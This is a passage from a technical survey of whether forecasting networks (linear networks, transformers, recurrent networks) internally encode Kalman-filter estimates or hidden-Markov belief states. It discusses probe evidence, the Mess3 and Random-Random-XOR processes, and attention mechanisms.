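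Much simpler rules also come close to the filter's estimate. The latest output alone explains 95% of its variance, and a plain average of the last four outputs explains 90%. In a slowly changing system like this one, a probe needs an R² well above 0.95 to provide much evidence that the network is filtering.

### From forecasts to the hidden layer

The network receives a vector z that contains the last L outputs and the last L control inputs. The first matrix, G₁, turns z into the hidden layer's activation, and the second, G₂, turns that activation into forecasts of the next H outputs. Sattar and colleagues train both matrices on a single long run of T steps to minimize squared error. The network never receives the matrices A, B and C or the noise levels.

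No predictor could recover the latent state in its original coordinates. A car's position and velocity describe its motion, but its current position and its position one step later describe it equally well. For any invertible matrix S, a system with latent state Sx and matrices SAS⁻¹, SB and CS⁻¹ (and its noise transformed to match) produces outputs with the same statistics as the original. At best, a predictor has an activation that an invertible matrix converts into the Kalman estimate, and fitting a linear probe is a way to find such a matrix.

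The proof starts with the window. The substitution in the scalar example works in general:

x̂ₜ = M zₜ + (A − FC)ᴸ x̂ₜ₋L

Here M contains the weights on past outputs and inputs. The leftover term shrinks geometrically with L, so the window only has to grow with the logarithm of the training run's length. The expected next H outputs are O x̂ₜ, where O stacks the matrices C, CA, CA², …, CAᴴ⁻¹. The best forecast is therefore close to O M z, which has the same form as the network's forecast G₂ G₁ z.

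The training loss is not convex, because the forecast contains a product of two unknown matrices, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. Sattar and colleagues prove that, with enough data, every local minimum is a global one, and every other point with zero slope has a direction in which the loss curves downward. With one weight in each layer, for example, the loss is essentially (g₂g₁ − c)², where c is the correct product. Its slope is zero where both weights are zero, but changing both in the right directions lowers the loss. The only other points with zero slope satisfy g₂g₁ = c, and all of them are equally good. Known results then guarantee that slightly randomized gradient descent finds a global minimum, but only if nothing limits the size of the weights. The network in the proof does have such a limit, and extending the guarantee to it is an open problem. The evidence that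 training finds the best weights therefore comes from simulations rather than from the theorem.

The remaining step bounds the error from finite data. Sattar and colleagues show that G₂G₁ approaches OM as the training run grows, because random control inputs and noise exercise every part of the system. Suppose for simplicity that the two products are equal and the hidden layer has exactly n units. If the columns of O are linearly independent, some matrix O⁺ undoes O, so that O⁺O is the identity. Multiplying both products by O⁺ gives:

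M = (O⁺G₂) G₁ = S G₁

The n × n matrix S = O⁺G₂ converts the hidden activation G₁z into Mz, which equals the Kalman estimate except for the small leftover term. S is invertible because M has rank n. With finite data, the squared distance between the two falls roughly as 1/T, so four times as much data roughly halves the distance.

Besides Gaussian noise, the proof assumes that the latent state does not grow exponentially, that each of its components eventually affects the outputs, and that the hidden layer has width n.

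### Why the horizon and the width matter

Suppose we observe a car's position but not its velocity. Ignoring noise, a car seen at 3 and then at 5 should next appear at 7, and so should a car seen at 7 both times. The one-step forecasts are the same even though the velocities are 2 and 0. The forecasts first differ two steps ahead, where they are 9 and 7.

If H is 1, the network can therefore forecast perfectly with a single hidden unit that encodes the predicted position. If H is 2, the forecasts are the predicted position and the predicted position plus the velocity. Both numbers pass through the hidden layer, so its activation must also contain the velocity. Sattar and colleagues guarantee recovery when H is at least n, though a shorter horizon can suffice if the system has several outputs. A much longer horizon weakens their bound because noise builds up in the more distant outputs.

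A recursive filter would need the velocity even to forecast one step at a time, since it has to move its estimate forward. The network computes each forecast afresh from the window, so it doesn't need the velocity.

The width limit matters just as much. A hidden layer with as many units as z has entries could copy the whole window and leave all the computation to G₂. A probe would still recover the Kalman estimate, because that estimate is a weighted sum of the window's entries and the probe could compute the sum itself. A probe would normally recover it even from a random first layer of that width. With only n units, the first layer has to compress the window, and the theorem shows that it must keep the filter's estimate.

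This result supports the decodability reading of the two-stage hypothesis, and the causal reading follows from the same algebra. Since G₂ equals OS in the idealized case, shifting the activation so that the decoded estimate changes by δ changes the forecasts by exactly Oδ, the correct amount. The result does not support the recursive reading, because the network has no earlier estimate to update. Sattar and colleagues note that their model's input-output behavior is similar to a Kalman filter's, but that it needs more parameters and memory. In their synthetic experiments, the network keeps a window of 50 numbers, while the filter carries forward a four-number estimate.

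### What the simulations add

The synthetic systems have four latent components, two control inputs and three outputs. Sattar and colleagues trained networks with a window of 10 steps on runs of 10,000 steps. They then drove each system with a slow sine wave of growing amplitude, fitted the matrix S by regression, and compared the converted activations with the Kalman estimates. The mean R² was 0.999 for a horizon of 1 and 0.998 for a horizon of 5. The distance from the Kalman estimate also shrank with longer training runs, as expected from the theorem.

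Results were similar on two benchmark systems. For an underwater vehicle with eight latent components, the mean R² was 0.995 at a horizon of 1 and 0.994 at a horizon of 5. For an aircraft with ten latent components, it was 0.979 and 0.980 at the same horizons, though one component had an R² of only 0.82 and 0.84. The vehicle benchmark has no measurement noise, so it falls outside the theorem's assumptions, and its outputs give some combinations of the latent components exactly.

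The theorem does not explain the high synthetic score at a horizon of 1. Three outputs can reveal only three combinations of the four latent components, so recovery is not guaranteed, yet the score matches the one at a horizon of 5. The training losses suggest a reason. In a separate search over widths, the average loss was 309.6 with one hidden unit, 0.67 with two and 0.62 with four, so two directions in the latent state accounted for almost all the predictable movement. If each component moves mainly along those two directions, an activation that encodes only them can score close to 1 on all four components. The test input makes this more likely, because a linear system's lasting response to a single sine wave also lies in at most two directions.

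Sattar and colleagues also fitted S on the same run that they used for scoring. The fit could therefore rely on regularities of that one input signal, although overfitting is a minor concern with 1,000 steps and only four coefficients per component. Fitting S on random inputs and scoring it on the sine wave would rule this out. Scoring each direction separately, including those in which the estimate changes little, would show whether the network had recovered all four.

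The width search weakly supports the idea that training reveals the true number of latent components. Four units had the lowest average loss, at 0.618, but seven had 0.621, and the standard deviations were about 0.04. Three units averaged 0.720, which was worse than two. At the global minimum, an extra unit can't raise the loss on the same data, so either the runs differed by chance or training sometimes stopped short of the minimum.

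### Transformers that match the filter's forecasts

A transformer usually has no layer narrow enough for the argument above to apply. Most of the evidence on transformers comes from constructions, which show what some choice of weights could compute, and from comparisons between forecasts.

In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) set a transformer's weights by hand. At each step, the transformer receives its own past estimates and the system's past outputs. From each recent pair of estimate and output, it computes the estimate that a Kalman update would give. Attention then averages these candidates, weighting each in proportion to exp(−βd²), where d is its distance from the newest candidate.

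The average should be close to the newest candidate, which comes from the latest estimate and output. When β is large, candidates far from the newest one get almost no weight, and those close to it barely change the average. Errors do not accumulate, because each update shrinks the errors of the previous estimate. In the scalar example above, with a window of four pairs, Goel and Bartlett's bound guarantees an error below 0.1 at every step if β is at least 724.

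The construction is recursive only because it takes its own earlier estimates as inputs. A transformer trained to forecast normally receives only the observations. Goel and Bartlett leave open what a trained transformer would learn.

Attention weights are never negative, but some prediction rules need both positive and negative weights. In the car example, the next position is twice the latest position minus the one before, so the weights are 2 and −1. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) show in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* that a single attention head on its own cannot represent such rules, and that its forecasts come out too smooth. For nonlinear systems with partial observations, they found that attention instead gathered earlier observations and later layers could reconstruct the state from a window of them, as in the earlier cases.

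Full transformers, which have more heads and layers, also forecast well. In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?* (2023), Balim, Du and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on outputs from 20,000 random linear systems, each with ten latent components and five outputs. They tested it on 1,000 new systems without giving it their matrices. Its errors were larger at first than those of a Kalman filter that had the exact matrices, which makes sense because the transformer had to work out how each system behaves. After about 20 steps, its errors matched the filter's. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports similar learning on held-out linear systems and adds that this ability develops gradually. Early in training, the model's forecasts stopped improving after a certain amount of context.

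In the study by Balim and colleagues, the transformer did worse on systems in which old disturbances fade slowly, as one would expect from a predictor that relies on a limited stretch of the past. It also did worse when the noise level differed from that in training, especially when the noise was larger. If both noise variances changed by the same factor, the Kalman gain and the best weights on past outputs would stay the same. A decline in that case would mean that the transformer had learned a rule tuned to outputs of a particular size rather than a general filter.

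Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, gave their transformer more information. For each random system, the input contained the transition matrix, the noise covariances and a sequence of up to 40 outputs. Each output was a noisy weighted sum of the latent state's eight components. The weights were drawn at random for every step, and the input included them too.

In one experiment, a transformer was trained to output the latent state itself. Its error approached the Kalman filter's as the sequence grew longer. This shows that a transformer can learn to estimate a latent state when the training data include that state, but the two-stage hypothesis is about networks trained without it.

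The relevant transformers are those trained only to predict outputs. Their forecasts also came close to the Kalman filter's on long sequences, and withholding the noise covariances made little difference. When Akram and Vikalo withheld the transition matrix as well, the forecasts most resembled those of a simple gradient-descent regression that treats the latent state as constant. When the latent state had two components instead of eight, the transformer again approached the Kalman filter, even though the filter had all the information withheld from the transformer. Performance collapsed when they also withheld the random weights that define each output. This would happen to any predictor, because the next weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the best forecast without them is always zero.

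To identify the transformer's method, Akram and Vikalo measured the mean squared difference between its forecasts and those of several standard algorithms. For linear systems with known parameters, this measure adds nothing to the ordinary forecast error. If m is the best possible forecast and f any other forecast from the same information, then:

E(y − f)² = E(y − m)² + E(m − f)²

The Kalman filter computes m, the prediction with the minimum error. The transformer's distance from the filter therefore equals the amount by which its error exceeds that minimum, and any equally accurate method would be just as close.

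Their results on a nonlinear system with two latent components illustrate the problem. The extended Kalman filter approximates the system by a linear one at each step, while the particle filter uses a cloud of random guesses. The table gives the mean squared difference between the transformer's forecasts and those of each method:

| Layers | Extended Kalman filter | Particle filter | Gradient descent | Ridge regression |
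|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.028 | 0.990 | 0.266 | 0.748 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.360 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.397 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.427 | 0.319 |

As the transformers got deeper, their predictions moved away from those of the regressions and toward those of both filters. Akram and Vikalo read this as a sign that larger models implicitly recover the latent state. But the two filters work very differently, and the transformer's predictions ended up close to both because both approximate the same best forecast. The regressions ignore how the state changes over time, so beating them shows that the transformer accounts for these changes, though it could do so without a filter.

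*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) shows that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the best forecast of the next observation is a linear function of a window of previous ones. A transformer could therefore make forecasts without running the recursion. It could fit a regression from each earlier window to the observation that followed it, then apply the fitted weights to the latest window. In the scalar example, the fitted weights would be close to 0.538, 0.195, 0.071 and 0.026.

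Neither Balim and colleagues nor Akram and Vikalo probed their transformers' activations, so their experiments establish only that the forecasts match. A probe would be especially informative in the second study because the output weights are random. Just before the next weights arrive, the transformer's input does not indicate which combination of latent components it will have to predict. If its activations at that point already encode all eight components of the Kalman estimate, it forms the estimate before using it. Otherwise, it may compute only the combination it needs from the past outputs after the weights arrive.

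Akram and Vikalo also describe how a transformer could carry out the Kalman recursion by breaking each step into 17 multiplications, divisions, additions and transpositions. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so each step of the recursion needs at least one layer. Their trained transformer had 32 layers and handled sequences of 40 outputs, so it cannot have run this procedure from the first output to the last. It could have started from a recent output or combined several updates at once.

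## Transformers trained on small hidden Markov processes

The transformer studies in the previous section compared forecasts but did not examine activations. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on hidden Markov processes with three to five latent states, for which the exact belief state is easy to compute, and looked for that belief state in the residual stream activations.

Shai and colleagues started from computational mechanics, a theory of what an optimal predictor must retain about the past. According to this theory, predicting a process usually requires more information than generating it, because the process is always in one latent state, while a predictor has to track how likely each state is. Even a process with three latent states can lead to infinitely many sets of these probabilities, or beliefs, which form a definite geometric pattern. The researchers predicted that the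 same pattern would appear in the activations of a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol.

### Mess3 and its fractal of beliefs

Shai and colleagues write the filter's predict and update moves as one formula. For each symbol y, a matrix T⁽ʸ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving from latent state i to latent state j and emitting y on the way. If the row vector η is the current belief and y is the next symbol, the new belief is:

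η′ = η T⁽ʸ⁾ / (η T⁽ʸ⁾ **1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the divisor is the forecast probability of y.

The main example, Mess3, has latent states a, b and c and symbols A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The process then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with no information about the state and sees an A assigns probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 to a, b and c. A second A raises the probability of a to 0.975. If the second symbol is B instead, the probabilities are 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052.

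Every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. After an A, the probability of state a is between 0.37 and 0.99, whatever it was before. Each symbol therefore shrinks the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy toward its own corner. The previous symbol had already done the same, so each copy contains three smaller copies, and this nesting continues without end, making the set of reachable beliefs a fractal.

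The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a window of ten symbols. After training, Shai and colleagues ran it on all possible sequences and recorded the 64 activations after the last layer at every position. They then used linear regression to map these activations to the three probabilities that make up the exact belief. The decoded points closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

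That error is small compared with the variance of each probability, which is already about 0.15 after two symbols, so the probe's R² must be above 0.99. Guessing from the latest symbol alone would give a mean squared error of about 0.02, roughly fifty times the probe's. The activations therefore also contain detailed information about earlier symbols.

As a control, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so that the targets still formed the fractal but no longer matched the sequences. The regression then mapped every activation to the center of the triangle. They also fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, which gave a similar error. When they repeated the analysis at several points during training, they found that the fractal emerged gradually as the loss fell.

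The shuffling and the cross-validation rule out a statistical accident, but one was never likely for Mess3, because there are 88,572 sequences of up to ten symbols and the regression has only 65 coefficients for each probability. The comparison across training is more useful because it links the pattern to what the transformer learned. But as its loss falls, the transformer also forecasts better, and for Mess3 a good forecast contains the information in the belief.

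### When the forecast fixes the belief

Write M(i, y) for the probability that the next symbol is y when the current latent state is i. The forecast is an average of these probabilities, weighted by the belief:

P(next symbol = y) = Σᵢ η(i) · M(i, y)

The forecast is therefore a linear function of the belief. If this function can be inverted, an accurate forecast determines the belief. The function can be inverted exactly when the rows of M are linearly independent, meaning that no state's forecast is a weighted sum of the other states' forecasts, even with negative weights. This requires at least as many symbols as latent states.

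Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols, and it satisfies the condition. The forecast probability of an A is 0.114 + 0.659 × the belief in state a, and the same formula relates each of the other two symbols to its own state. The belief can therefore be calculated from any accurate forecast, as in the two-state process.

The regression on the last layer shows slightly more than this. A transformer's output head computes the logarithms of probabilities (up to a constant) as a linear function of the normalized final activation, but the belief is linear in the probabilities themselves. If we rescale the log-probabilities to give the correct belief after two As, the same rescaling gives 0.418, 0.614 and −0.032 after an A and a B, where the correct values are 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. An accurate output therefore guarantees only that a linear probe will come close. The remaining error may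 be small because of a real preference for linear encoding, or just because a regression with 64 inputs can combine several curved functions of the belief.

The same limitation applies to newer work. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five small processes running in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3. Each combination of the five outputs was encoded as one of 432 symbols, with nothing in the symbol to show its five parts. A belief about the whole system can vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. When the processes were independent, the activations came to vary in about 10 dimensions, and linear regression recovered each of the five beliefs. The paper states that the belief about each of these processes corresponds one-to-one with the forecast for its next output.

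The form of the output also partly explains why so few dimensions are enough. When the parts are independent, the probability of a combined symbol is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The output head can therefore produce all 432 log-probabilities from a final activation that varies in at most 12 directions. A transformer would gain little from keeping 242 dimensions at that point, whether or not it represented the parts separately in earlier layers. More surprisingly, when the processes were not quite separable, the transformers still learned the separate beliefs first during training, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and added further dimensions later.

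### Random-Random-XOR

Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) is a stricter test because an observer's forecast does not determine the observer's belief. The process emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. It then repeats with two new random bits. The observer sees a continuous string of bits and does not know where the groups of three begin.

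The process has five latent states. In the first, a new group is about to begin. In the next two, the group's first bit was 0 or 1. In the last two, both random bits have appeared and the coming XOR bit is 0 or 1. Only these last two states affect the next forecast:

P(next symbol = 1) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (belief that the XOR is 1 − belief that the XOR is 0)

A belief over five states can vary in four dimensions, but the forecast is a single number, so two observers with different beliefs can make the same forecast. If one knows that the first bit of the current group was 0 and the other knows that it was 1, both give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 1. But the first knows that the next two symbols will be equal, and the second knows that they will differ.

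The filter for RRXOR can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. Shai and colleagues could decode these beliefs from the trained transformer, but only by joining the activations of all its layers into one vector. They then compared the distance between every pair of beliefs with the distance between the corresponding points in the transformer's representation, and the two agreed closely (R² = 0.95). When they replaced the distances between beliefs with distances between forecasts, the R² was only 0.31. For Mess3, both comparisons gave a good match, as expected when the forecast determines the belief.

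These two numbers depend on the probe more than they may seem to. Shai and colleagues appear to have measured the distances after the regression had mapped the activations onto beliefs. If so, a regression that fits well will always give distances that closely match those between the beliefs. The 0.31 would then mostly describe RRXOR itself, in which distances between beliefs have little to do with distances between forecasts. The regression's fit is the evidence about the transformer, because the regression could not have fit if the activations contained only the forecast.

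Overfitting is also a more serious concern here than for Mess3. RRXOR cannot produce most long strings of bits, and only 1,046 strings of up to ten bits can occur. Joining four layers of 64 numbers gives the regression at least 256 inputs, so it could explain about a quarter of the variance even in random targets. Shai and colleagues describe shuffling and cross-validation controls only for Mess3. For RRXOR, they do show that the regression's error fell as the transformer's loss improved during training. This is good evidence that learning contributed to the result, because the number of regression inputs stayed the same throughout.

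A transformer can also predict RRXOR perfectly without encoding the belief linearly. Shai and colleagues cite an example whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. Accurate prediction therefore does not require the linear encoding that the trained transformers learned. Shai and colleagues also cite work in which Keenan Pepper found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks.

### A belief spread across layers

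The probe could not recover the belief from any single layer of the RRXOR transformer, including the last. In the Mess3 transformer, individual layers did represent the beliefs well, and the last layer was one of them.

Shai and colleagues had already suggested a reason in the April 2024 forum post that first presented their results. Just before the output, the transformer needs only the next-symbol forecast, so it can discard any distinction between beliefs that give the same forecast. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves a general version of this point. For some processes, a model can predict the next token accurately even though the input to its output head is not a belief state. The same is true of models trained to predict several future tokens at once.

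This accounts for the last layer but not for the earlier ones. If the transformer completed its estimate before turning it into a forecast, some layer should contain the whole belief, but the linear probes found no such layer. A single layer may still contain the whole belief in a nonlinear form. Alternatively, the transformer may compute parts of the belief at different depths and use or overwrite some of them before the others are ready. In that case, estimation and forecasting overlap, and no single layer ever contains the whole belief that the regression recovers from the joined layers.

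The output head reads only the last layer, so it cannot use the joined vector directly. The RRXOR result therefore supports only the weaker claim that the activations as a whole contain the belief, not that the network forms a complete estimate and then reads its prediction from it.

The theoretical argument for expecting a complete belief is also weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network can't go back to earlier symbols, so if it merged two beliefs that give the same forecast for the next symbol, its predictions would get worse a step or two later. A transformer's may not, because it can still use the earlier symbols. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and hypothesize that the information about the belief must be present somewhere across the layers at each position.

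The belief could also be a by-product of predicting the next bit. To predict the next bit of RRXOR, a transformer needs the last two bits and the probability that the next bit is an XOR. To calculate that probability, it has to determine which of the three possible starting points for the groups are still consistent with the string. Together, these provide most of the information in the belief, so a probe might recover the belief even if no later position used it.

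### How attention approximates the filter

The findings above do not explain how a transformer computes beliefs from symbols. Piotrowski and colleagues studied this in the simplest useful case, a transformer with a single layer. There, attention can read only the embeddings, the vectors that represent each symbol and its position. An MLP then processes each position separately. The belief at a position appears only after the MLP, and no attention layer follows to pass it to later positions. The recursive reading of the two-stage hypothesis therefore cannot be true of this architecture.

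Their proposal, as in the two-state example that gave 1.04, is that attention adds a separate correction for each past symbol. Let π be the belief before any observations, zₛ the symbol at position s and d the current position. Piotrowski and colleagues call the result the constrained belief:

r(d) = π + Σₛ [P(state at d | zₛ) − π], with s running from 1 to d

Each term is the change in belief that zₛ would cause if the observer had seen no other symbol.

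For Mess3, these terms have a simple form. Let α be the probability that a state emits its own symbol and x the probability of moving to each of the other states. Right after an A, the belief in a is α, which differs from the starting value of 1/3 by α − 1/3. The beliefs in b and c differ from 1/3 by half as much in the opposite direction. At every later step, the chance that the state has changed multiplies these differences by 1 − 3x. If c(z) is the vector of differences for symbol z, then:

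r(d) = π + Σₛ (1 − 3x)ᵈ⁻ˢ · c(zₛ)

The factor 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, and Piotrowski and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a spectral algorithm for this reason. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, one of the settings they examined, the factor is 0.55. The belief in a then compares with the exact one as follows:

| Symbols seen | Constrained belief in a | Exact belief in a |
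|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A, A, A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| A, B | 0.347 | 0.316 |
| Many As in a row | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum gives too much weight to repeated evidence. The exact filter gives a second A less weight than the first, because an observer who has just seen an A already expects another.

The constrained formula looks very much like the output of an attention head, which is a weighted sum over positions:

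attention output at d = Σₛ w(d, s) · vₛ

In a single-layer transformer, the value vector vₛ depends only on the symbol at position s and on s itself. The weight w(d, s) determines how much of vₛ reaches position d. If the two sums match term by term, the weight on an earlier symbol should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x with each further position, whatever the symbols are. The value vectors should point in three directions, one for each symbol, toward the corners of the belief triangle.

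Attention can implement the formula even though its weights must sum to one. Far from the start of a sequence, the weights can be 0.45, 0.25, 0.14, 0.07 and so on, which sum to one and fall by the required factor of 0.55. If each value vector is c(z) divided by 0.45, the weighted contributions match the formula. The attention sum then already includes the current symbol's full contribution, so that symbol's embedding should add almost nothing in the directions of the triangle.

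### Testing the predictions

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate transformer on about 15 million symbols for each combination of α and x. They analyzed the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Unlike a linear probe, this method is not fitted to the correct beliefs, so it cannot pick out a faint pattern just because it matches them.

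With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the attention weights hardly depended on the symbols and decayed with distance at close to the predicted rate. The value vectors formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle, and the embeddings lay near its center. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained beliefs. The MLP then stretched some regions and compressed others, producing a different fractal that matched the exact beliefs.

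Processes that change state often provided an even better test. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the state always changes, so an A one step ago is evidence against state a now, while an A two steps ago is evidence for it. A symbol's contribution therefore has to change sign with each step into the past. A single attention head can't do this because its weights are never negative, which is also why one head can't extrapolate the position of a moving car.

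The theory therefore predicts that these processes require a second head. Transformers with one head forecast worse on them, and their activations showed only an incomplete version of the belief geometry. With two heads, the forecasts improved and the correct geometry appeared. As predicted, the heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions, with one head adding evidence from symbols an even number of steps back and the other subtracting evidence from symbols an odd number of steps back. This is stronger evidence than a good probe score, because changing the architecture changed both the representation and the forecasts in the way the theory predicted.

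For Mess3, the constrained belief can be described more plainly as a rescaled count of recent As, Bs and Cs, in which older symbols count for less. A transformer could keep such a count without representing anything that deserves to be called a belief until after the MLP. The theory of Piotrowski and colleagues has the advantage of predicting when the signs must alternate and, from the transition probabilities, the rate of discounting.

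The embeddings for the first two positions in a sequence pointed in the opposite direction from the predicted one, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why. Their formula fits the activations after attention closely when α is between 0.2 and 0.6, but gradually less well outside this range. Simplex (2025), the research organization that Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded, also says the theory works well for these activations, though not perfectly.

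The range from 0.2 to 0.6 includes α = 1/3, where the symbols carry no information. Within this range, each symbol is only weak evidence, so adding the symbols' contributions separately loses little. When symbols are more informative, each new one makes the older ones more redundant. In the scalar Kalman example of the previous section, the latent state keeps 90% of its value at each step, but the filter's weight on a past output falls to 36% of its previous value at each step. The constrained formula does not account for this redundancy and discounts an old symbol only for the chance that the state has since changed. A transformer may need to discount old symbols faster to forecast strongly informative processes well, which could explain the poorer fit.

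Shai and colleagues started this line of work by decoding a fractal from a four-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Their experiment used α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, well outside the range where the constrained belief closely fits the exact one. With these values, the constrained belief in a is 1.29 after two As and 3.10 after ten, while the exact belief after ten is 0.989. Later layers would have to correct this large overshoot, so it is uncertain whether their transformer used the same method.

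The MLP's contribution is also less well understood than attention's. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the MLP as continuously warping one fractal into the other, but they do not derive the form of this warping. The activations also do not lie entirely in the plane of the triangle. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the two main directions account for 89% of the variance after attention but only 77% after the MLP. In the published conference version of the paper, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to deeper transformers and report that later layers refine the approximate belief from the first layer.

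### Why the account fails for Random-Random-XOR

The constrained formula depends on each past symbol being informative on its own, but in RRXOR no symbol before the latest one is. Suppose an observer who knows nothing else sees a 0. The probability of the state that follows a group's first bit being 0 rises from 1/6 to 1/3, the probability of the state that follows a first bit of 1 falls from 1/6 to zero, and the other three probabilities stay the same. One step later this difference disappears, because the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either first bit.

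Every term in the formula except the one for the current symbol is therefore exactly zero. The constrained belief is the same after every string that ends in 0, and the resulting forecast is always 50%. A transformer that followed the formula would never learn to predict the XOR bit.

Participants in a 2025 research hackathon put the RRXOR probabilities into the formula and reached the same conclusion. They also trained a four-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer. As in the original study, they recovered the belief geometry by joining all the layers. In the last layer, most heads gave less weight to older symbols, and the value vectors clustered loosely by symbol. Both features resemble the Mess3 mechanism, though in Mess3 they appeared in the first layer.

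The participants called this evidence preliminary, with good reason. The theory does not predict that attention weights decay in RRXOR. The nonzero eigenvalues of its transition matrix all have magnitude 1, so even if earlier symbols had contributed to the formula, their influence would not have faded. Decaying attention is therefore not a reliable sign of constrained belief updating. The transformer also may not have learned the process well. The lowest possible loss was 89% of its actual loss, but on ten-bit strings a model that always gave each bit a 50% chance would score about 85% on the same measure. The 89% would be stronger evidence of learning if the training strings were much longer.

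RRXOR can be predicted in parallel, but only by combining symbols before treating them as evidence. If the third of three consecutive bits is not the XOR of the first two, those bits cannot form a complete group, which permanently rules out one of the three possible alignments of the groups. After 1, 0, 0, for example, a new group can't be about to begin. The two remaining alignments are equally likely. Under one, the next bit is the XOR of 0 and 0, which is 0. Under the other, it is random, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 75%.

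A transformer could check every set of three consecutive bits in parallel in its early layers, collect the violations for each alignment in a later layer, and then use the last two bits to make a forecast. It would never update a previous belief, and different parts of the belief would become available at different depths, which fits the finding that the probe needed all the layers. To test this explanation, a researcher could erase the activation that marks a violation. The alignment it had ruled out should then become possible again at all later positions, and the forecasts there should change by the amounts Bayes' rule predicts.

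## Recurrent and state-space networks on hidden Markov processes

A recurrent network cannot directly access earlier symbols, so maintaining a belief state is more useful to it than to a transformer. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) compared the two kinds of network on the same processes.

The researchers trained a transformer and three recurrent networks. The plain recurrent network computes each activation from the previous one and the current symbol. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) also have gates, learned multipliers that control how much of the old activation is kept and how much new information is added. Each network had four layers of 64 numbers and learned only to predict the next symbol in sequences of eight. One of the four processes was Mess3, with the same parameters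 that Shai and colleagues used. No HMM with a finite number of latent states can generate the other three, so they required a more general kind of belief.

### Beliefs that are not probabilities

The filter for an HMM multiplies the belief vector by a matrix for the observed symbol and rescales the result. This arithmetic still works if some entries are negative, as long as no sequence has a negative probability. The vector then no longer lists probabilities for latent states, but it still contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. Some processes have a short vector of this kind even though an HMM would need infinitely many states to produce them.

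One of these is the Bloch Walk, which has four symbols, 0 to 3, and a belief vector of two numbers, x and z. With the parameters from the experiments, the forecasts are:

P(0) = 0.25 + 0.0687z and P(1) = 0.25 − 0.0687z

P(2) = 0.25 + 0.0687x and P(3) = 0.25 − 0.0687x

Both x and z start at zero. A 0 raises z and a 1 lowers it, and either one reverses the sign of x. The symbols 2 and 3 do the same with x and z exchanged. After a single 0, z is 0.275, so another 0 is slightly more likely than before. A second 0 would raise z to 0.511. A 2 would change z to −0.264, and the probability of a 0 would fall to 0.232. An early 0 can therefore make another 0 more or less likely, depending on the symbols that came after it.

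These are the rules for repeatedly measuring a qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, and x and z are two of its coordinates. Only this arithmetic is quantum, since the data are ordinary strings of symbols and the networks run on ordinary computers. The process differs from an HMM in the shape of its set of beliefs. A three-state HMM's beliefs form a triangle, with certainty only at the corners, and any HMM with finitely many states has finitely many corners. A slice through a qubit's possible states is a disk, and every point on its edge represents a kind of certainty.

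The other two processes, FRDN and the Moon process, have no finite HMM. FRDN has a finite quantum description, and its belief vector needs three free numbers. The Moon process has no finite quantum description either, which is why Riechers and colleagues call it "post-quantum", but its belief vector needs only two free numbers.

### Decoding the belief vectors

For each network, Riechers and colleagues concatenated the activations of all layers and used linear regression to map them to the belief vector, weighting each sequence by its probability. The fit was good for the trained networks in all 16 combinations of architecture and process, but poor for networks with random weights. For the transformer and the LSTM on the Bloch Walk, training reduced the typical error by more than 80%, leaving less than 4% of the squared error. The comparison with random weights is valuable because an untrained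 network sometimes does as well as a trained one, as the next section describes. Riechers and colleagues trained only one network per combination, so the results do not show how much the fit varies between training runs.

The Bloch Walk is also a harder test than Mess3 in that a network has to combine symbols to fit the belief vector well. The latest symbol alone explains only a little over a quarter of the variance in that vector. Adding a separate contribution for each earlier symbol barely helps, because the sign reversals reduce a symbol's average effect to about 2% after one step. The formula that Piotrowski and colleagues derived for attention therefore fails here, much as it does for RRXOR.

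But the forecast still determines the belief, as it does for Mess3. In the Bloch Walk, z is the difference between the probabilities of 0 and 1, divided by 0.137, and x is calculated the same way from the other two probabilities. The forecast also determines the belief in the Moon process, so for all three processes a good fit may reflect only good forecasts, whatever the architecture.

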